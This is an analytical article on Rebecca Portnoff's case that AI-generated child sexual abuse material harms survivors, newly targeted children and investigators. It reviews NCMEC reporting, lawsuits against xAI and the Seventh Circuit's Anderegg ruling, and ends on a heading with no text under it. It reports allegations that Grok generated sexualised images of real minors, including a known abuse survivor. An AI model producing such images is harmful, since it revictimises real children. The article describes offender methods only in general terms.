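# Rebecca Portnoff on how AI-generated child abuse material harms victims and burdens investigators

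## Who Rebecca Portnoff is and what she argues

Rebecca Portnoff is a computer scientist at Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. She argues that AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) harms survivors of past abuse, creates new victims, and slows the search for children who are in danger now. She thinks it is a mistake to regard this material as victimless, or at least as a lesser problem than other CSAM, as some people do because nobody has to abuse a child in front of a camera to make it. CSAM means images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Offenders have also produced it with generative AI since capable image generators became freely downloadable in 2021 and 2022. The term AI-generated CSAM covers both fully synthetic material, where a model generated the whole picture, and partly synthetic material, where someone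 altered a real photograph or video, whether or not a real child appears.

Portnoff has worked on child protection for her whole career. In Thorn's *Meet the Team* (2023), she recalls studying computer science at Princeton and then, early in her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, cold-calling charities and police officers to ask how technology could support them better. Those conversations led to her dissertation on using machine learning against child sexual abuse and other illegal activity online. It included a tool for tracing traffickers through the classified ads they post, according to IFLScience's *AI Helps Track Down Sex Trafficking Gangs Through Bitcoin Data*. Portnoff, Huang and colleagues explain in *Backpage and Bitcoin* that police needed such a tool because there were far too many ads to read by hand, and it was very hard to tell an ad for a trafficked person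 from an ad by an independent sex worker. Their tools grouped the ads by true owner. She now describes a similar difficulty with AI images, where a few victims have to be found among more material than people can search.

A police contact pointed her to Thorn towards the end of the doctorate. By 2023 she was its head of data science, and IWF's *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff* gives her title as Vice President of Data Science & AI. (The IWF is the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK body that finds and removes CSAM online. Portnoff is one of its trustees.)

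### How an image reaches the police

Much of Portnoff's argument is about police work, and it is hard to judge without knowing how abuse images reach the police. In the United States, the process usually starts with a company. Federal law requires US platforms that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run since 1998. Companies can also look for the material by comparing uploads with NCMEC's list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files its analysts have confirmed as CSAM. This comparison, known as hash matching, is voluntary. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had chosen to take the list, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

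NCMEC also uses hash matching to sort the files it receives. The same pictures circulate for years, and one child's images have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Hash matching identifies files that analysts have already labeled, so staff can focus on newer ones, where the abuse may still be going on. They label those with the type of content, the children's apparent age range and other details that help police decide which reports to open first.

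Pfefferkorn describes what happens next in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. NCMEC tries to locate the user who sent or received the file, and may also try to locate the victim. It then sends the report to the relevant police agency, which in the US is often an Internet Crimes Against Children task force. But 77% of the 2025 reports concerned uploads by users abroad, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. Some reports stall at this stage because NCMEC cannot work out where the offense took place, as happened with more than 10% of those the industry submitted in 2025.

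Locating a suspect doesn't necessarily identify the child. Victim identification is a separate job, and it relies heavily on people studying the backgrounds of images and videos. NCMEC's *Every Image is a Crime Scene* (2024) recounts how two employees began doing this in 2002. They listened for the call letters of a radio station playing in the room, or looked for a troop number on a Brownie uniform. Analysts still work this way, and a shop's bag in an unusual color can be enough to start a line of inquiry. By 2024 the team had 30 analysts, who reviewed as many as two million images and videos a week, and NCMEC was searching for more than 37,700 unidentified children. Agencies also check with NCMEC, Interpol or Europol whether someone has already found the child. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains that a needless second search can put a child who is already safe through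 more police interviews about a closed case.

One of the two employees, Michelle DeLaune, kept notes on identified victims in a stenographer's notebook. Prosecutors used that information to prove in court that the children were real and not computer-generated. So people were asking whether a pictured child existed at least two decades before the current image generators, though the question then came up mostly at trial, after police had found the child.

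### The argument in the 2025 interview

Portnoff set out her case in *Generating Safety Not Abuse with Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*, an interview with Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast Pondering AI. PodcastAI's *Pondering AI* listing dates the episode to August 20, 2025. Portnoff compared investigators' work to searching a haystack. Officers already have to search an enormous amount of material for children who need urgent help, she argued, and openly shared AI models let offenders add photorealistic material at scale.

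She added the caveat that although NCMEC's latest figures at the time showed a 1,000% rise in reports of AI-generated exploitative material, those reports still made up "less than half a percent" of the total. (For 2025, NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports out of 21.3 million, and more than 1.1 million of the AI-related reports came from a single company's checks of AI training data.) Even after an elevenfold increase, reports that make up half a percent of the total add little to the number investigators must sort through. For the claim about investigators to hold, either the growth has to continue or a synthetic image has to take up much more of an investigator's time than an ordinary report does. In the interview, Portnoff relied on the growth, saying that the jump itself deserved attention.

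The way files are sorted also gives decent reason to think AI-generated images take investigators extra time, though it doesn't show how much. A newly generated image matches no hash on file, so it should end up among the new images that analysts have to examine themselves. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff explain in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that platforms do not always mark such files as AI-made, partly because they worry about wrongly labeling a picture that may show a child at imminent risk. An investigator may then search for a child who does not exist. Partly synthetic material may well involve a real child, but the editing can erase the background details that would have led police to that child.

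Her second concern is revictimization, meaning new harm to a survivor when images of past abuse circulate again or when someone uses them to make new ones. Portnoff said that offenders take openly shared models and fine-tune them, or train them further, on a small set of existing abuse images to produce new material of particular victims. The half-percent caveat does little to weaken this part of her argument, because new images harm a survivor regardless of what share of CyberTipline reports involve AI.

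Nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude or sexual image, extend the harm to children who had not been abused before. Portnoff said that offenders make such images for sextortion (threatening to spread real or fake sexual images to obtain money, more images or sexual acts) and that minors make them to bully classmates. She cited a survey in which one in ten minors knew of cases where peers had done this, though the share who have done it or suffered it could be much lower. She also mentioned that NCMEC had received an average of 812 sextortion reports a week, but that number covers all sextortion, most of which may have nothing to do with AI.

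Portnoff mostly wants to prevent these harms. She thinks the field still reacts to each one after it appears, and that lawmakers focus on the synthetic images when they should also look at how companies build the models. She acknowledges that a skilled offender could undo the protections in an openly released model even if its developer had followed every recommendation. Another obstacle is that US law makes it illegal to prompt a model for abuse material, even for developers testing its safety. She nonetheless called the problem solvable, and said people's responsibility for solving it should depend on how much power they have to act, whether or not they caused the harm.

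### From the 2023 report to the 2025 paper

Portnoff's argument developed over three documents. The first was *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory dated June 24, 2023. Offenders were already using open-source image models to make CSAM, and Portnoff and her co-authors expected sexual content indistinguishable from photographs to become common "in the very near future". They also considered how this might affect society and how developers could limit the damage.

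The next month, Thorn and another organization, All Tech Is Human, convened a working group of AI companies, according to their comment to the US standards agency NIST, *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. The two organizations published the group's work as *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). It mostly gives developers, hosting services, social platforms and search engines practical guidance, such as keeping CSAM out of training data, assessing models before hosting them, and removing models optimized for abuse. The preferred citation lists fourteen authors, with Portnoff first, and seven of them came from companies, including AWS AI and Stability AI.

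Its opening pages contain most of what Portnoff said in the interview a year later, including the haystack comparison. They also contain two claims she left out of the interview. One is that AI-generated CSAM increases demand by desensitizing society and feeding the appetite for abuse material. The other is that text models can give offenders practical help with committing and concealing abuse. Thorn and All Tech Is Human were as cautious about scale as she was later, calling the prevalence of the material "small, but growing".

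The October 2025 paper, whose full title ends with the question "What's the Harm?", is the most direct reply to the idea that such material is harmless. Ó Ciardha and colleagues sort the known and potential harms into seven kinds:

- sexual images of real children, including known victims
- coercion, grooming and sexual extortion
- normalization and desensitization
- a gateway to offending
- adolescents' use of the tools against their peers
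- weaker protection and detection of children at risk
- production for profit

The paper is a review that draws on earlier research, news stories and reports from industry and child protection groups, with no new experiment or survey. The seven items should not all be read as Portnoff's personal argument, because she is the third author and is credited only with review and editing. Caoilte Ó Ciardha, a senior research fellow at the University of Kent, wrote the original draft and conceived the paper with John Buckley, a former head of child safety at Google. Portnoff contributed in a personal capacity, with a note that the paper does not necessarily reflect Thorn's views.

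This matters most for the claims about normalization and the gateway to offending, which concern the material's effect on people who view it. Portnoff made neither claim in the interview. When Nevala brought up how such content shapes children's sense of what is normal, Portnoff replied that she was no expert in behavioral psychology and turned to who should prevent the harm. The claims that are most clearly hers are about investigators, survivors, and children whose ordinary photographs someone has sexualized, because she makes them under her own name and has repeated them since 2024.

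Thorn has a stake in this issue. According to IWF, hundreds of police agencies, hotlines and technology companies use the products that Portnoff's team builds. Some of the companies Thorn serves develop or deploy generative AI, according to the 2025 paper's declaration of interests. In the interview, Portnoff said that a company wanting to clear abuse images from its training data needs in-house expertise, access to industry hash lists or the budget for an outside vendor. Thorn itself supplies detection tools to platforms. Concern about AI-generated CSAM presumably increases demand for such tools, but Thorn also has a reason not to be too hard on AI developers, since some are its clients.

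A subtler problem is that few organizations produce the evidence. When Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that sorting real from synthetic images delays the response to children in danger, they cite three works, including a report from the IWF, where Portnoff is now a trustee, and the 2023 report she co-wrote. Their figures on what young people know and think about fake nudes come largely from Thorn's own surveys. The figures may still be right, and groups that work with investigators every day are well placed to notice a new problem early. But because several of the citations behind her argument lead back to Thorn or its close partners, they provide less independent confirmation than the same number of unrelated sources would.

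## Material made from images of real children

Portnoff's claim about survivors is easier to check than her claim about investigators because it doesn't depend on how much AI-generated material exists. It is true if offenders make new images of people whose abuse was filmed years ago and doing so hurts those people. Since early 2026, some of the evidence has come from lawsuits, so it relies less on Thorn and its partners, though plaintiffs and their lawyers have their own reasons to make it look strong.

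### How a survivor's images reach a model

Developers can train image models on CSAM without intending to, because they use billions of captioned pictures, often collected from the web by automated tools that take whatever is there. In 2023 the researcher David Thiel found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a widely used public dataset of 5 billion captioned images. Jankowicz (2026), in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, reports over 3,000 suspected instances, or fewer than one image in a million. The dataset's maintainers have since published a corrected version, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that developers had already trained early versions of a popular image generator on data that included some of the illegal material.

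So a survivor's images can end up in training data simply because nobody checked. It doesn't follow that the resulting model can produce a likeness of that survivor, since a few thousand pictures among billions may leave little trace of any one face. (Whether such training data makes everything a model produces harmful is a separate dispute.)

Fine-tuning is deliberate, and its results resemble a particular child much more closely because the offender chooses pictures of that child. The developer's original training data may have contained no abuse images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that carefully filtering that data can still make a model harder, though not impossible, to adapt in this way. Offenders can also use AI to alter an existing abuse image without training a model, which NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists among the ways they revictimize known survivors.

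Hash lists offer survivors little protection against newly generated images, which won't match anything on a list even if it includes every earlier image of the same child. Platforms can catch copies of a new image once an analyst has reviewed it and added its hash to the list, but an offender can generate another in far less time than the review takes.

### Jane Doe's lawsuit against xAI

On August 26, 2026, a survivor using the name Jane Doe 1 sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in San Jose, California. xAI makes Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The company became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July. NCMEC first identified Doe as a victim in the early 2000s, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), and images of her abuse have circulated for nearly two decades. CyberScoop's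 *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* cites her lawyers as saying that police have sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of files from the series showing her abuse. An FBI program still alerts her when the images surface.

Her lawyers make four main allegations:

- xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse.
- Grok generated new abuse images of her, some of which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified.
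- xAI by default treats public posts on X and Grok's own output as training material, so new images of her may have fed back into the model.
- xAI chose weak safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" for its video tool, while competitors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta largely block requests for sexual images.

No court has ruled on any of these. The second seems the best supported, because a child protection body outside the dispute reportedly recognized Doe in the images. But the public knows of that identification only through the complaint, and xAI has not yet had to respond to it in court.

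The second allegation could be true even if the first is false. Grok can alter photographs that users supply, so it could have produced new images of Doe without xAI training it on the old ones. The complaint alleges that xAI's dataset included files with Doe's well-known hash values, but it gives little detail about training. Nothing public indicates that xAI used LAION-5B. CyberScoop reports that the hash values appeared in the Grok deepfakes themselves, which is hard to take literally because a new image has a new hash.

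If the training allegation is right, it is fairly damning, because hash matching is good at finding old, catalogued files. The allegation may also be fairly easy to test. If the case reaches an exchange of evidence, an expert could compare xAI's training data with the list of known files, assuming the company has kept the data.

Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports the allegation that Grok was also trained on images it had generated, and says this could create a cycle. The allegation seems to rest mostly on xAI's terms of use, which allow the company to train on such images but don't show that it did. Even Jankowicz, a campaigner against sexual deepfakes who has been a target of them and firmly sides with Doe, writes only that the model "may have learned" from what it created.

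Doe's lawyers also cite research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It found that Grok produced more than three million sexualized images in the 11 days to January 8, 2026, including over 23,000 that appeared to show children, or about 2,000 a day. This volume makes it more plausible that Grok would have produced images of a known victim if users asked for them. But the research isn't evidence about Doe herself, and images that appear to show children may not show real ones.

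xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, and SpaceX gave The Star's report no immediate comment. The nearest thing to an answer is what Musk wrote in January, months before the suit, when he said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. He has also put the responsibility on users. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI acted on this in July by suing a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM, the first such case according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*. Blaming users is a possible defense for the images Grok generated. It does much less against the training allegation, since xAI decides what data it trains on.

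Doe is asking for damages, a jury trial and an order that xAI destroy any illegal material it holds. She relies on Masha's Law, a US statute that entitles victims of federal child pornography offenses to at least $150,000 per violation. Her lawyers want to represent a class of thousands. At that minimum, 1,000 people with one violation each would be owed $150 million.

As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report of an answer from xAI or a ruling in Doe's case. Another suit over Grok deepfakes, which four people brought in the same court, may show how xAI will defend this one. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that the company asked the judge to pause the case and move it to Texas, and opposed the plaintiffs' use of pseudonyms. The judge allowed the pseudonyms. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*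 reports that in late September the judge refused to pause or transfer what appears to be the same case. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether Grok harmed anyone.

Portnoff's argument depends more on whether the new images exist than on whether xAI is liable for them. Even if a court held only the users responsible, Doe would still have had to learn that someone had made new abuse images of her.

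### Children with no earlier abuse images

Children can become victims through ordinary photographs of them. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in a separate case in 2026, and their lawyers have since added more plaintiffs and a second defendant, the image-model company Stability AI. Lieff Cabraser (2026), the law firm representing them, says that a man used the girls' real photographs, some of them from social media, to generate sexual images and videos with xAI's technology. Police have arrested him. The firm also says he traded the generated material for sexually explicit content of other minors. If so, he used images that can be made without abusing a child in person to obtain material that may well have involved such abuse.

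One of the added plaintiffs, a Wyoming woman in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images, according to Michigan Public (2026). She also accuses the company of failing to meet its legal duty to adequately report suspected exploitation to NCMEC.

Cases like hers may be more typical than the usual focus on classmates and online strangers suggests. NCMEC counts more than 275 children identified in 2024 and 2025 as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM, and says that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. This is probably the most reliable figure available on real victims, because it is a count of children rather than of reports, images or opinions. It is also a minimum, since it excludes children who haven't been identified. NCMEC doesn't say how many offenders were relatives, or how many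 of the children had been abused before. But when the offender lives with the child or sees them often, a fake image could be a sign of physical danger as well as a harm in itself.

### Classmates

Pupils who make sexual images of other pupils often use nudify apps. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which a small number of US adolescents said they had made fake nudes of peers with tools they found through app stores, social media or web searches. They gave arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying as reasons. Some may not have understood how serious this was, but the images can still spread beyond the school.

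The figure Portnoff quotes, that one in ten minors knew of peers who had done this, comes from a different Thorn survey. It shows that the practice has reached many young people's social circles, but not how many children it has happened to. If one boy in a school of 1,000 makes a fake nude of one girl and 100 pupils hear about it, one in ten pupils know of a case, but there is one victim. In a 2024 survey of law enforcement professionals, 56% said they had come across nudify tools used on minors, which also could mean one case each or dozens.

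Thorn also found that 84% of teenagers and young adults think deepfake nudes cause real psychological, emotional or reputational harm to the person shown. This is a measure of opinion, and most of those who answered were presumably not victims. It does suggest that young people mostly don't regard these pictures as a harmless joke, which makes it harder to explain peer abuse as simple ignorance. (Someone can of course know that a thing is harmful and still underestimate how far it will go.)

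xAI itself hasn't contested the harm in its challenge to a Minnesota law against nudification technology, which allows fines of $500,000 per instance. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused in September 2026 to block it while the case continues, and wrote of the "undisputed harm" from the technology, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports. The word describes the two sides' positions at an early stage. The judge had not weighed psychological evidence, and the constitutional question is still open.

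### Strangers who extort

Sextortion used to require a real sexual image, which the offender usually got by persuading the child to send one. NCMEC has seen cases where a child refused, and the offender generated a fake image and used it as blackmail to get real ones. A child can therefore follow safety lessons and still be threatened with exposure. The threat works as long as the child believes that friends or parents would think the picture was real, or would be upset by it anyway.

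It is hard to say how common this is. In a 2024 study of financial sextortion, Thorn and NCMEC found threats involving fabricated sexual images in 11% of the reports where they could tell what tactics the offender had used. That share can't be reliably applied to the 812 sextortion reports a week that Portnoff mentioned, because the 812 covers sextortion of every kind, while the 11% leaves out sextortion for sexual images or acts and reports too vague to classify. Offenders' tactics may also be easier to identify in some kinds of case than in others, so the true share could be higher or lower. The data are from 2024 or earlier, and image tools have since become much better and easier to find.

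Still, 11% is a substantial minority for a tactic that became easy only a few years ago. The study found no fabricated image in most of the reports it could classify, so it would be wrong to present sextortion as mainly an AI problem.

### What is known about psychological harm

There is good evidence that sextortion can do severe damage. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite studies in which victims commonly describe shame, helplessness, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and some cases have ended in self-harm or suicide. That research covers sextortion in general, and much of it probably involves real images. The claim that a fake image has the same effect is an inference, though a reasonable one, because much of the fear is of what other people will see and believe.

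Most of the evidence about harm to children whose ordinary photographs were altered is testimony. Victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, even when the material is entirely synthetic. The mother of one of the Tennessee plaintiffs described watching her daughter have a panic attack after learning of the images. Accounts like these show that the harm happens, but not how often, how long it lasts, or how it compares with the harm from photographed abuse. The mother's account also reached the public through lawyers who are seeking damages.

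The Tennessee case shows one way the harm could last. AI-generated images of the plaintiffs are now in NCMEC's database, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect them to receive notices for the rest of their lives whenever the files turn up in a criminal investigation. Doe has received similar notices for years because of photographed abuse. If the lawyers are right, girls who were never photographed being abused will receive them too.

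With hundreds of thousands of files already in circulation, it is harder to say what a synthetic image adds to the harm for survivors like Doe. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think the known effects of circulating abuse images, including post-traumatic symptoms, shame and self-blame, are "almost certain to persist" when offenders use AI to multiply or alter the material. They are extrapolating from research on photographed abuse, but the inference seems safe because survivors have the same reasons for distress as before and some new ones.

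They say it is not yet clear whether AI-generated material causes a distinct trauma. They suggest that survivors' memories of the abuse could become distorted, and that survivors may feel especially helpless when the abuse keeps changing instead of only resurfacing. Both ideas are plausible but are still hypotheses. The evidence shows that material made from images of real children has victims, but not whether it harms them as much as a photograph of abuse does. Testing for a distinct trauma would require comparing survivors who know only that their old images still circulate with survivors who have also learned of new ones.

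## Images that show no identifiable child

On August 25, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects a man's private possession at home of obscene AI-generated images that depict no real child. Such images are the hardest case for Portnoff's view that AI-generated CSAM is not victimless. A survivor like Doe, or a girl whose photograph a classmate altered, can recognize herself in other AI-generated images, but nobody can in these, so any harm has to come from how people make them or what they do with them.

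The case did involve a real child, the recipient of the images. According to *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), Meta reported to the CyberTipline in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent AI-generated images to a minor's account. Police traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his Wisconsin home. YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026) gives the recipient's age as 15 and the Justice Department's count of the images as roughly 13,000. Prosecutors charged Anderegg in May 2024 with producing the material, distributing it, transferring it to a child under 16, and possessing it. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the other three, and the government appealed. It conceded that the images in the charges didn't show an actual child and that it couldn't link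 them to one.

### The Seventh Circuit's reasoning

The full opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces, starts with obscenity law. In the US, sexual material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment generally doesn't protect obscene material, but in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having it at home.

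The Court later treated CSAM more strictly. In 1982 it held that material made with real children has no First Amendment protection, obscene or not, because making it abuses the children and circulating it harms them further. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it let states ban possession of such material even at home, because Ohio was trying to protect victims and destroy a market, not to control what people think. Congress then extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appeared to show minors. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because nobody had abused a child to produce the images. Congress tried again in 2003 with the provision that prosecutors later used against Anderegg. It covers images of children who don't exist, but only if the images are obscene.

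After the ruling, the law in the Seventh Circuit (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) looks roughly like this:

| Material | Selling or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child | Can be a crime | Can be a crime |
| Shows no real child, obscene | Can be a crime | Protected |
| Shows no real child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The government argued that Anderegg's case differed from *Stanley* because his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet, which brought the case under Congress's power over interstate commerce. Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, answered that this didn't change what the charge punished, and he agreed with the trial judge that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only pornography of adults, but Lee thought the decision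 depended on where Stanley kept the films, not on what they showed.

That left the question of whether the government had reasons as weighty as Ohio's. It offered four, and Lee found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of them in 2002:

- Offenders could use the images to groom children. (The Court had said that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because it might reach children.)
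- The images could normalize abuse and so encourage it. (The Court had wanted a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to actual abuse.)
- Banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM. (The Court had found this implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children if computer images would do.)
- Realistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people over real images, and send investigators looking for children who don't exist. (The Court had said that the government can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.)

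The 2002 decision applies less neatly to this case than the list suggests. The law struck down then also covered images that weren't obscene, so some of the Court's answers assumed that the government was suppressing speech adults were free to make and sell, but nobody has a right to sell obscene images. *Stanley* also left open the possibility that compelling reasons could override the right to possess some material at home. So the Supreme Court could probably uphold the possession ban without overruling either decision. An appeals court has less freedom, and Lee admitted to "some misgivings" about the result.

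The ruling is also narrower than YAC News reported when it said the court had struck down the federal ban on home possession. The court held the ban unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg, and the government can still try him on the other three charges. Altered photographs of real children are a separate matter, because the Supreme Court declined to consider them in 2002 and called them closer to ordinary CSAM. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, had similarly written that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not faked sexual images of teenage girls.

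Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit called a defendant's reliance on *Free Speech Coalition* "misplaced" because the law covered only obscene images. That reasoning concerns obscenity in general, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with a ruling about the home.

Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Joshua Kolar, saying that the courts would benefit from Supreme Court guidance "if an appropriate case should arise." Lee noted that in 2002 Justice Thomas had left open the possibility of a narrow ban on otherwise lawful images if technology ever made the laws against real CSAM unenforceable. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, technology may now have reached that point.

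Several commentators have since made the same request, including two writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that AI-generated CSAM at scale warrants at least a second look at the 2002 rationales. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still calling on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World predicted in *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) that the case would probably reach the Court.

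The panel decided only that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons, which leaves open whether the images do harm.

### The case for harmlessness

The philosophers Moen and Sterri (2018) defended material of this kind on moral grounds before today's image generators existed. Their defense covered fictional depictions and child sex robots as well as computer-generated images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who disagree, summarize the argument as claiming that making and using such material may not be inherently harmful where no real child is involved, and that for some people it could serve as an outlet that prevents real offenses.

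An AI-generated abuse image can harm children even when it shows no identifiable child. The model that produced it may have been trained on photographs of real abuse, so the victims' images are used again without their consent. Realistic images also burden investigators, who may have to work out whether the child exists before they can rule out a rescue. Time spent on a generated image is time taken from finding children who are being abused.

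The Supreme Court's 2002 remark about producers is a version of the same idea, and it seems too optimistic. It depends on the image being what the producer wants. Someone who abuses a child at home and films it may mainly want the abuse, and unlimited free synthetic pictures wouldn't change that. Substitution is more plausible for people who only view the images.

According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, peer-reviewed work rarely advocates this position outright. They report anecdotally, however, that it causes friction inside technology companies, where some people give sexual material about fictional minors lower priority because they think it less harmful or worry about free expression. So the argument may matter most as a reason for companies to do less about such material.

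Moen and Sterri defended only material that involves no real child, and several of the paper's replies don't address that narrow claim. It is true that offenders use generators to make images of identifiable children, and that teenagers use them against classmates. But these points work better as arguments against making the generators widely available, since the same software can often produce both kinds of image.

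### Abuse images in the training data

Another reply is that these images are connected to real victims, because training datasets such as LAION-5B have contained CSAM. The advocacy group PACT made a similar argument in its response to the ruling, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, objecting that such material "is not created in a vacuum" because models learn from existing images.

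Portnoff's own work shows why this can't be a general answer. The 2025 paper, citing her 2024 guidance for developers, warns of compositional generalization, in which a model that has learned from harmless pictures of children, and separately from adult sexual content, may be able to combine the two. A developer could remove every abuse image from the training data and still end up with a model that can produce CSAM, which is a reason to add other safeguards. But this also complicates the claim that all such material has victims, because some of it may not derive from any actual abuse.

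Generated abuse images can harm children even when they show no identifiable child. Some image models were trained on data that included photographs of real abuse, so their output may draw on those victims' images without resembling any of them. Realistic images also burden investigators, who may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist while a real child is still being abused. "Generative ML and CSAM: Implications and Mitigations", a 2023 paper Portnoff co-wrote, warns that photorealistic generated material could make real victims harder to identify.

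Lee's concurrence raises a version of the argument that the government hadn't made and that would matter more. If people want real abuse images to train models on, the market for synthetic images could increase demand for real ones, which would revive the concerns behind *Osborne*. Offenders who fine-tune models on abuse images do create some such demand. It is much less clear whether this leads to new abuse, because so much old material is already in circulation. Lee thought the record was insufficient to decide.

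### Whether viewing leads to abuse

An image could make its viewer more dangerous even if no one was harmed in making it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. Some people who use pornography compulsively build up a tolerance and look for more extreme material, which AI can supply on demand. Others have a sexual interest in children but hold back because of their moral beliefs or fear of the law, and they may see synthetic images as a safe exception.

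The second possibility is the more serious problem for the substitution argument, because these people would be new users, for whom the images replace nothing. Confusion about the law could make this more common. The paper cites a 2024 survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a UK charity, in which 40% of adults either believed AI-generated CSAM was legal or weren't sure. It also cites an IWF report that some forum users discussed sharing AI images with non-offenders as a "gateway" to real CSAM. This is good evidence of what those users hoped for, but not that sharing AI images leads non-offenders to real CSAM.

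The paper's best evidence for escalation is an anonymous dark-web survey of CSAM users by Insoll and colleagues (2022). Those who used the material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought direct contact with children, particularly online. Many also feared that their use would cause their behavior to escalate. But the survey can't establish that viewing led users to seek contact, because people with a stronger sexual interest in children might do more of both. The respondents also chose to take part, and may differ from users who ignored the survey. And without a comparison group of similar people who don't view CSAM, the survey can't be used to estimate how many offenses viewing might have prevented.

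Diamond and colleagues (2011), by contrast, studied Czech population data, and their results suggest that wider access to pornography, including CSAM, may go along with lower rates of sexual offending, including child abuse. This was a natural experiment, in which researchers observe a change they didn't control, so anything else that changed in the country over the same period could explain the result, such as victims' willingness to go to the police. Population figures also can't show whether the people who used the material would otherwise have offended.

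The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because synthetic material could be a substitute for some people and a gateway for others. Suppose that 1,000 people start using it, and that it keeps 30 of them from abusing a child but leads 20 others to abuse one. (These numbers are invented.) National figures would show ten fewer offenders, even though 20 people had abused children because of the images. A study that followed the users would find those 20.

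Neither study was about AI-generated images. Insoll and colleagues conducted their survey when capable image generators were just becoming available, and the Czech data are much older. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that the earlier case for a harmless outlet is out of date because current tools can produce more extreme and more personalized material than Moen and Sterri had in mind. This is fair, but it also weakens the older evidence for escalation.

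The Seventh Circuit judges reviewed some of the research themselves and called it "inconclusive." They cited a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, in which 43.9% of CSAM possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or at the same time as the offense. They also cited a 2012 report in which the commission wrote that most research at the time suggested viewing CSAM doesn't cause people to commit sex offenses without other risk factors. The 43.9% figure describes convicted offenders, and it can't show whether the viewing or the other conduct came first.

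### Who has to prove what

With evidence this weak, much depends on who has the burden of proof. In US courts the government has it, and it lost partly because it repeated its arguments from 2002 without better evidence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues place the burden on those who claim that AI-generated CSAM is harmless, or less harmful than other CSAM. They call that claim extraordinary and say it demands extraordinary evidence.

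Both positions can be reasonable because they answer different questions. A state should need strong evidence of danger to others before it imprisons someone for what he keeps at home. A company can rely on much weaker evidence in refusing to let its model produce such images, since refusing does very little harm unless the substitution argument is right. But "extraordinary" seems too strong for the claim that nobody is harmed when a person generates a picture of an invented child and keeps it private. The word fits much better for the claim that making this material freely available to millions of people would lead to no additional abuse.

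The paper concedes that a carefully controlled form of synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, might help some individuals live without offending, and that researchers could study this within strict legal and ethical limits. The material could not depict real children or draw on representations of them. That condition probably rules out most current image generators, since a model that can produce a realistic child was presumably trained on pictures of real ones. US law would be another obstacle. The right in *Stanley* doesn't extend to obtaining obscene material from someone else, so a clinic that gave such images to patients could face distribution charges even if the patients could lawfully keep them at home.

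## What the 2025 US reports show about the burden on investigators
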